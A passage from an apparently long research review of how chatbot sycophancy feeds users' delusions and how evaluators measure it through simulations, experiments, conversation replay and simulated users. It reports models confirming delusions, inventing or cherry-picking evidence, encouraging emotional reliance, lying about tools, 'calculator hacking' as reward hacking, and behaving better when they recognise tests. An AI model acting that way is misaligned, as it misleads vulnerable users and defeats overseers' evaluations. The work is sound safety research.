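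If the echo explanation is right, the user is the driver, and the user's messages are labelled less accurately than the chatbot's. Suppose the labeller misses a delusional message from the user but catches the chatbot's echo of it, and the user then repeats the claim. The chatbot's message now helps predict the user's second message, but only because it preserved information missing from the label on the first. Nalatore and colleagues used continuous measurements and linear equations, so their formulas don't give the size of this error for yes-or-no labels. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error.

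The labeller's input also included the three messages before the one being labelled. This context helps in interpreting a reply such as "exactly, that's what I thought", but it could also lead the labeller to flag an innocent message because it followed a delusional one. Such errors would create false evidence of influence at the same short distances where the user and the chatbot appear to affect each other. The researchers could test for this by labelling a sample of messages both with and without the other party's text.

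All 19 people said a chatbot had harmed them, so the estimates may exaggerate how much chatbots influence users in general. The statistical model also leaves out corrections and refusals, so it can't estimate how much a chatbot's disagreement would have reduced later delusional messages. The evidence fits mutual influence, but it also fits a chatbot that only echoes the user, combined with imperfect labels and a shared cause behind both sides' messages.

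### A simulated reasoner who still spirals

Simulations can show whether a chatbot's agreement can produce a false belief in a user who started without one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user starts with 50% confidence in each of two opposing claims, such as "I am being watched" and "I am not being watched". In this example, the second claim is true.

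In each round, the user states one of the claims, chosen with probability equal to their current confidence in it, so a user who is 70% sure of being watched says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one to the user. Finally, the user updates their confidence, assuming that the chatbot picked the evidence impartially.

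An impartial chatbot picks evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply instead gives whatever evidence most supports the claim the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim when reports supporting it outnumber those supporting the true one by 12. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

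Each level of sycophancy was tested in 10,000 conversations. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and their rate reached 50% when every reply was sycophantic, since the chatbot then gave no information about the truth. The cause is a feedback loop in which a user who leans slightly towards the false claim states it more often, receives more support for it and leans further. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, produced fewer spirals at every level.

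Banning false statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, spiralled much less often. The risk was still significantly above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell at higher levels because constant agreement is easy to detect. Combining both measures still left some risk, partly because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy than false statements do.

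In the simulation, the same user, starting with the same beliefs, almost never spirals with an impartial chatbot, so the spiral doesn't require a prior delusion or poor reasoning. But the user's stated opinions are also necessary, because they determine what the chatbot confirms. Like the simulation behind the amplification paradox, this one shows that something can happen without measuring how often it does. Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too strong for the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. A real person who gives little weight to anything a chatbot says would be safer.

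In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) developed a similar theory and tested it on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is "increases by two". Someone who then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes more confident in that guess without learning anything, while seeing 2, 8, 14 would show them that it is wrong.

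When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule behind a number puzzle, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With the ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which examples to give, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5 points. This result was statistically equivalent to that of a version told to confirm whatever the participant guessed. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating, though probably not enough to explain such a large gap. The user's guess influenced the model, and the model's unprompted tendency to choose examples that fit it kept the user from correcting that guess. The puzzle carried no emotional weight, and people may defend beliefs about their own lives differently.

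### Experiments that assign people to a chatbot

Random assignment removes the hidden causes that confound analysis of the logs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

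People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale of how much they were in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an invented conflict, and the effects were larger. Participants also trusted the approving replies more and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

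These results show that a chatbot's replies can change how people judge their own behaviour. They don't show how much of the difference came from approval, since the other group's chatbot told people they were wrong. If approval raised the rating by 0.2 points and disapproval lowered it by 0.8, the gap would still be 1 point. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

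In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that disapproval produced part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

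In the longest of these trials, also run by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people spent three weeks either without a chatbot or talking every other day about personal matters with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The sycophantic group did not become more certain of their views than the neutral group. But they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the trial could not reproduce a delusion that builds up in one long conversation.

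The comparison also matters for political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots. Chatbots that agreed with participants made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Some participants instead talked to an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The effect of one-sided facts fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that a chatbot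 can mislead by selecting true facts.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that everyday sycophancy pushes people to extremes. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or decided without any chat. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive these people apart.

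The more sycophantic version reduced this convergence, so the chatbot's behaviour mattered. But even that version did not push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information that comes with it. That would make them more like Chandra and colleagues' warned user than their trusting one.

An evaluator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on whether they compared it with a less sycophantic one or with no chatbot. A developer choosing between two models needs the first comparison, while testing the claim that the user would have come to the same harm anyway requires the second. Neither result transfers easily to delusions, because the decisions were mostly about small sums of money, the chats lasted at most four minutes, and harm the chatbot did to one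 or two people could go unnoticed in an average over 1,510.

A company could study delusions without encouraging them by using the randomised release described earlier. It would give half of its users a model that questions implausible claims more readily, then count how many users in each group adopt false beliefs. At the 0.048% rate in the Claude data, a million conversations with the existing model would contain about 480 cases, so a million conversations per group would probably be enough to detect a 20% drop. The researchers would have to score the users' messages without looking at the chatbot's replies. Otherwise, a more sceptical chatbot would lower the count even if no user's beliefs had changed.

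## Replaying real conversations through another model

A randomised release exposes real people to a model that may harm them. Replay lets an evaluator compare two models before anyone uses the new one, because the users' side of the conversation already exists. The procedure is simple:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations.
2. Cut each one just before a reply, keeping everything up to and including the user's latest message.
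3. Have each model write the next reply.
4. Score all the replies by the same rule, without telling the scorer which model wrote them.
5. Compare the rates.

In the van exchange, an evaluator could cut the conversation after the user says the van is starting to feel deliberate, then have an old and a new model each reply 100 times. If the old model confirms the surveillance 40 times and the new one 5 times, the difference can't come from the user, because both models received the same words. It must come from the models, or from any settings or instructions that differed between the runs. The result applies only to that one reply and doesn't show how the conversation would have continued.

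The old model has to write new replies too. Evaluators often select conversations because the original replies were bad, which makes those replies an unfair baseline. Suppose the old model confirms the surveillance half the time, and the evaluator collects only transcripts in which it did. The original replies will have a harm rate of 100%, while new replies from the same model will have a rate of about 50%. A new model that is no better would therefore seem to halve the harm rate.

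### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team removed identifying details and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It then had each new model reply to conversations from when an earlier model was in use. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, and the team used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

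The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test. The team registered them on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. It first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so it made the final forecasts after the release but without knowing the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Across three launches, there were 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), including all four for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations, was right 54% of the time. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

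Predicting exact rates was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and assuming that none would change worked about as well overall. The simulation did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

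The table gives some of the results as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

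The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It did worse on emotional reliance, where the forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's rate and the actual rate was two and a half times as high. This may be because reliance develops between a user and a particular model over many conversations, and conversations with GPT-5.2 can't contain any attachment to GPT-5.4.

The method also has difficulty with rare behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even the forecast rate for reinforcing delusions, 3.1 per 100,000, amounts to only about six cases in 200,000 replies, so chance alone could change it considerably.

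### Old conversations and unrealistic tests

A forecast made this way can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old model was in use, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from the period when it was in use. Any difference in harm rate between these new replies and GPT-5.4's replies in real use had to come from the test environment, since the model and the conversations were the same.

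The test environment caused most of the largest errors. In the earlier comparison of GPT-5.4's replies to old and current conversations, the difference in conversations changed rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, while the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it says it has since corrected.

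Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may give a different result a month later. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, the team had a language model imitate the tools. Another model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use. OpenAI has since used replay for later models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

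An unrealistic environment matters less for comparing two models than for predicting a rate, because it affects both. But it can still hide a difference between them. If one model misbehaves only when it can search the web, the two will look the same in a test without web search.

Replay has two advantages that partly make up for these problems. Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Replay also avoids the week-to-week changes that affect ordinary logs. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, but an evaluator who compared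 a week of logs from before a release with a week from after it could easily mistake the variation for an effect of the new model.

### A fault that no user asked for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI describes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training in a way its developers did not intend. A user who asks a question involving arithmetic neither asks for a fake search nor benefits from one.

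Replay provides good evidence that the model, rather than the user, was responsible. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had GPT-5.1 reply to conversations from 2023 and 2024, and calculator hacking appeared about as often as in the model's real use. The people in those conversations could not have been steering the model towards calculator hacking, because no model did it yet. According to Williams and colleagues, an automated check of GPT-5.1's replies to older conversations would have found the problem before release.

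The forecast for GPT-5.4 failed on calculator hacking, which was rare in the simulation but common in real use. Finding little of a behaviour in a replay is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors usually can't get a company's private user conversations. The main public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their transcripts be published without identifying details.

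Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts differed from the real rates of misbehavior by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes them useful for spotting large differences between models but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

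The results depend heavily on the behaviour. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis of five OpenAI models, errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat is also a poor source for studying delusions that develop over weeks. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who confide a fear of surveillance may also be less willing to have their conversations published.

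Companies can't share their users' data with each other, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 public conversations through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated conversations, and the two studies ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and could have had the same bias.

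### Replaying conversations that went badly

Because delusional conversations are rare in ordinary use, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 18 of the 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had often shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. At each user message, the model under test received the stretch up to that point and wrote one reply, which GPT-5.1 scored using written descriptions of each behaviour. The researchers then discarded the reply and returned to the original transcript for the next test. In earlier checks, this kind of automated scoring had agreed with human raters in about 78% of cases.

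The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour, measured on the stretches selected for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
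| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4 when replying to the same users. These users were often deeply involved in a delusion, and the conversations had already gone wrong. That context can't fully explain Grok's rate, because every model received it and most endorsed delusions less often. One behaviour isn't enough to judge a model's safety. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rarely endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better, and within Google's Gemini 2.5 family the larger model did worse on delusions.

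The researchers chose the worst parts of unusual conversations, so the figures don't estimate how often these models endorse delusions in general. That choice also helps explain why GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often as the original chatbots when it replied again. Some improvement was bound to appear, as in the earlier example of transcripts selected for bad replies.

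Moore and colleagues also point out that the replay lacked the original system prompts, the chatbot's memory of other conversations and possibly the exact version of the model. If these had made the original replies worse, the replay would underestimate the harm in real use. An evaluator could separate the effect of this missing context from the selection effect by choosing conversations based only on what the user wrote.

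*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the product around the model matters. The researchers ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the ordinary chat interface and some through the programming interface (API) that most automated tests use, and found large differences between the two. An evaluator who replays conversations through the API may therefore be testing something quite different from what users had.

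### Inherited prefixes

Replay's main weakness is that the prefix contains the old model's replies. Suppose an evaluator replays the van exchange from the point where the user mentions the clicking on the phone line and asks who could be behind it. The old model has already written that three days is no coincidence. A new model might have talked about parking permits instead, and the user might never have mentioned the phone. But the new model has to continue a conversation in which the assistant has already confirmed the surveillance. If the evaluator then sends the next user message from the transcript, it will be the user's reply to the old model, not to what the new model just wrote.

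Replaying one model's conversations through another can hide a large difference between them. For example, an old model might confirm a user's claim of surveillance in 40% of its first replies, and a new model in only 5%. Both models then confirm it in 60% of second replies if the first reply did, and in 5% if it did not. An evaluator who replays only the second reply, using the old model's conversations, would get 27% for both models and conclude that they are equally harmful. In real use, the new model's rate for second replies would be under 8%, even if users wrote exactly the same messages. The replay misses this difference because it replaces the new model's first reply with the old model's.

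The bias can also favour the new model. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools in conversation, warns that good earlier replies can raise a model's later scores by giving it examples to copy. A model that continues a safer model's conversations may therefore look safer than it is.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the earlier conversation affects a model's result, using conversations in which the user's requirements change along the way. The study selected cases where one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model received the successful model's conversation, including that model's replies, it passed 62.5% of the time. When the successful model received the failing model's conversation, it failed 60.4% of the time. Giving a model a conversation from its own earlier run never changed the result. Because the two models had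 disagreed in all the selected cases, the average effect across all conversations would be smaller.

Model rankings seem less sensitive to who wrote the earlier replies. In *TurnWise* (2026), having a weaker model write them changed the scores but usually not the order of the models. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Keeping another model's earlier replies is probably a modest problem for ranking models on ordinary traffic, but a serious one for the long, already distorted conversations in DelusionEval.

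*Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) describes how Anthropic deliberately uses inherited prefixes to test whether a model can recover from a bad start. Newer Claude models continued real conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.1.

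In a similar test, Opus 4.5 corrected earlier sycophancy in only 10% of cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet when another model played the user from the start, both were much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. Avoiding sycophancy at the start of a conversation and correcting it later thus appear to be partly separate abilities. Both matter in practice because users may continue old conversations with a new model after a company replaces the previous one.

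### Ways to avoid inherited prefixes

The simplest remedy is to replay only the first message of each conversation, before any model has replied. This compares the models fairly, but it misses harm that develops gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, 2026) tested models on conversations, written with mental health support workers, in which a user showed signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Some users gave all the signs at once, while others spread the same signs over 21 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standards in 68 to 97% of conversations when the signs came at once and 59 to 87% when they were spread out. Other models' results dropped more.

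In DelusionEval, adding 350 earlier messages to the prefix raised GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. A test that used only the first message of each conversation would not detect this increase.

Another option is to keep all the user's messages and have each model write every reply from the beginning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) did this with three generations of OpenAI models, using the same scripted user messages in ten-turn conversations about subjects such as grief and loneliness. However, the conversation may stop making sense. If the new model has said that the van is probably harmless, a user who answers "that also explains the clicking" is referring to an explanation the model never gave.

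Real users' messages also reflect the model they were written to. When Chen and colleagues gave a second model only the user's messages from a conversation with a first model, the second model's result still changed to match the first's in about half of the selected cases. When the messages came from the second model's own earlier run, its result changed in 3.6% of cases. An evaluator can instead have a language model write new user messages in response to each reply, but those messages don't come from a real person.

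Regenerating replies also introduces random variation, which can be mistaken for an effect of the change. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which models had done worse on a task than when they received all the instructions at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages and had the model regenerate the later replies. At least one replacement improved the final answer in 63.7% of the conversations, but most replacements made no difference.

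Some of these improvements could have come from regenerating the replies alone. To check this, Li and colleagues regenerated replies without replacing anything, for a subset of conversations with one model, and found that the replacements helped more than regeneration alone. Studies that compare chatbots by regenerating earlier replies need a similar control, such as running the old model again on its own users' messages.

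The most realistic remedy is the randomised release described earlier, in which each model writes its own replies and real people respond to them. This exposes people to possible harm and requires the company's cooperation, as well as a very large sample for rare behaviour. For example, cases of reinforcing delusions rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 replies. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size would require about 2.4 million replies from each model, or more if the cases came from a few heavy users.

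A randomised trial measures the model's whole effect, including any change in what users write, so it can't show how much any single reply contributed. Replay can help separate these effects. The evaluator takes conversations from both groups, cuts them at the same turn, and has one fixed model write the next reply in each. Because the trial assigned users to models at random, a consistent difference in the harm rate of these replies must come from how the two models had already shaped the conversations.

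## Testing models with simulated users

A simulated user responds to what the tested model writes, unlike the user in a replay, whose messages come from a conversation with another model. The evaluator gives a language model a description of a person, such as someone who has begun to think they are being watched from a parked van, and has it write that person's side of the conversation one message at a time. This puts no real person at risk, and the evaluator can choose which simulated user talks to which chatbot.

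### Crossing users with models

In a crossed design, every kind of user talks to every model, so differences in who uses each chatbot can't distort the comparison. Here are invented scores for two models and two users, where a higher score means more harmful replies:

| | Calm user | Suspicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 9 |

The overall average is 4. Model A averages 2 and Model B averages 6, so each model is 2 points from the overall average. The calm user averages 2 and the suspicious user averages 6, so each user is also 2 points from it. If these effects simply added up, the suspicious user would get a 4 from Model A and an 8 from Model B. The actual scores are 3 and 9, and the calm user's scores also differ from the sums by 1 point. These 1-point differences come from the combination of user and model.

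Statisticians measure variation by squaring such differences and adding them over all the cells. The models contribute 4 × 2² = 16, the users also contribute 16, and the combination contributes 4 × 1² = 4, so the shares are 44%, 44% and 11%. The combination corresponds to the joint part of a harm rate, but it is measured from the average of all the cells instead of from the old model and its users.

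If each pairing is run only once, an evaluator can't tell whether a score reflects the pairing or chance. Model B might have scored 9 because it happened to produce a bad reply. Repeating every pairing several times shows how much the scores vary by chance.

### The SIM-VAIL grid

Weilnhammer and colleagues built a large grid of this kind with a framework they call SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote the user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The intents were to have a belief confirmed, get permission for something risky, find reassurance that allows avoidance, depend on the chatbot, play down symptoms, and glorify an extreme state. The team ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots,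 producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

Crossing the vulnerabilities with the intents showed that users with OCD generally received the least concerning replies, except when they tried to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky, such as making their checking rituals more efficient. Newer models mostly scored better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's Grok models were an exception.

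The control user was a psychologically healthy adult who had the same six intents and held 18 conversations with each chatbot. Chatbots behaved better with this user, but the two users' requests also differed in seriousness. The healthy user might be thinking of overspending or quitting a job, while the user with psychosis might be thinking of confronting imagined persecutors. Some of the difference in chatbot behavior may therefore come from the seriousness of the request and not from signs of illness.

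To check the automated scoring, 27 doctors rated single exchanges from the conversations. Their instructions included an example in which the chatbot treats the user's suspicion about a white van on their street as awareness of "subtle energies", and explained why that is concerning. The doctors' ratings correlated with a judge model's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* similarly found that GPT-5's grades agreed with each of two human graders more closely than the humans agreed with each other. A likely reason is that individual people rate inconsistently. The judge model is therefore about as good as an additional doctor, though a single doctor's ratings are not a very reliable standard.

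Agreement was higher for whole conversations. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of them and agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.73. GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations almost as Claude Opus 4.5 had (0.91). However, two models can share a bias, and a bias towards particular chatbots would look like a real difference between those chatbots. When four of the chatbots served as judges, they scored their own replies an average of 0.9 points lower than the other three judges did. Self-scoring did not affect the main scores because Claude Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine chatbots tested.

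### How much came from users and how much from models

Weilnhammer and colleagues don't report the shares of variation that came from users and from models, but readers can calculate them from the paper's F statistics. An F statistic is the variation linked to a factor, averaged over the factor's degrees of freedom, divided by the variation between repeated runs. Degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons, so a factor with five vulnerabilities has four. Multiplying F by the degrees of freedom undoes the averaging and gives the factor's total variation, in the same units for every factor. Because every profile was paired with every chatbot equally often, these totals don't overlap.

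| Factor | F | Degrees of freedom | F × degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 105.72 | 4 | 422.9 |
| Intent | 26.68 | 5 | 133.4 |
| Vulnerability with intent | 17.42 | 20 | 348.4 |
| Chatbot | 102.40 | 8 | 819.2 |
| Vulnerability with chatbot | 4.65 | 32 | 148.8 |
| Intent with chatbot | 2.31 | 40 | 92.4 |
| Vulnerability, intent and chatbot | 1.60 | 160 | 256.0 |

Vulnerability, intent and their combination all describe the user, and together they total 904.7. The chatbot accounts for 819.2, and its two-way combinations with vulnerability and intent total 241.2. The user profile therefore accounts for about 46% of the variation assigned to these effects, the chatbot for 42%, and the two-way combinations of chatbot and user profile for 12%.

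That leaves out the three-way term, which covers cases where a chatbot reacts to a particular pairing of vulnerability and intent in a way that neither predicts alone. With it included, the shares are about 41% for the user, 37% for the model, 11% for the two-way combinations and 12% for the three-way one. But much of the three-way share is probably due to chance. A factor with no effect has an F of about 1, so 160 degrees of freedom would contribute about 160 of the term's 256 by chance, leaving 96. Subtracting the amount expected by chance from every row gives shares of about 45%, 42%, 9% and 5%. These shares all exclude variation between repeated runs, which made up about a fifth of the total variation in scores.

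The shares depend on which users and models are in the grid. In the invented example above, suppose Model C replaces Model B and scores 2 with the calm user and 4 with the suspicious one. The users' share rises from 44% to 80% and the models' share falls to 20%, even though Model A and the users are the same. Adding more chatbots as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4.5, or dropping the users with mania, would also change the 46% and 42% shares.

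The scale also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the minimum of 1 with almost everyone, so its scores had little room to fall with easier users. This makes it look less sensitive to users than the other chatbots, which increases the share for combinations. The 46% figure also does not measure how much users were to blame.

### Instructions to cause failures, and stopping after one

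Two design choices make it harder to separate the user's influence from the model's. First, the simulated user was instructed to elicit failures and adapted its messages to each reply. If one chatbot immediately confirms that the van is suspicious, the simulated user doesn't need to argue further, but it tries a different approach with a chatbot that talks about parking permits. The more careful chatbot therefore faces more pressure from the same profile, which probably makes the gap between the two chatbots smaller than it would be with identical messages. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and it may be better at playing a persuasive user with mania than one with OCD, so differences between profiles may partly reflect its acting ability.

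The effect of such instructions is uncertain. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran a sample of their simulations with and without guidance to make the model fail. The model failed in 39.8% of conversations with the guidance and 35.9% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12 percentage points, so the guidance may have had no effect or may have raised the failure rate considerably.

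The other choice was to end a SIM-VAIL conversation once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. This hides any recovery and gives resistant models more chances to fail. It can also make harm appear to escalate. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of being harmful, whatever came before, and the conversation stops at the first harmful one. If the evaluator fills in the missing turns by repeating the last score, 10% of conversations will have a harmful score at turn one and 65% at turn ten, even though the model's behavior never changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in missing turns this way when they grouped conversations by how their risk developed.

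They also continued 766 conversations to the full ten turns to check how much early stopping mattered. The average score rose by only 0.23 points, and about 84% of conversations stayed in the same group. Early stopping therefore seems to have distorted this study's results only slightly, though it could matter more in a test where models often correct themselves.

Changing the simulated user and the judge had a larger effect, though the researchers tried this with only one model. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below the next-best score in the original test, GPT-5's 3.02. But the scale starts at 1, so the score went from indicating almost no concerning behaviour to indicating some.

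Because both roles changed together, the higher score could come from a more effective simulated user, a stricter judge or both. Having each judge score both sets of transcripts would separate the two effects. The comparison with 3.02 is also uneven, since the other eight chatbots were not tested with the new simulated user and judge. If all nine scores had risen by 0.9, the ranking would be the same but the original scores would be too low.

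### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users, like the sock puppets in the YouTube audits, are informative only to the extent that they behave like real people. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But they judged the messages one at a time, and a set of messages can be unrealistic even if each message is plausible, for example if every simulated user mentions their lack of sleep and real users rarely do.

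Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared whole sets of conversations. They took about 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked on a single task, such as writing a job application or managing a health problem, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns measure how much each simulator's patterns of feedback and personal disclosure differed from those of real users, with 0 meaning no difference.

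| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
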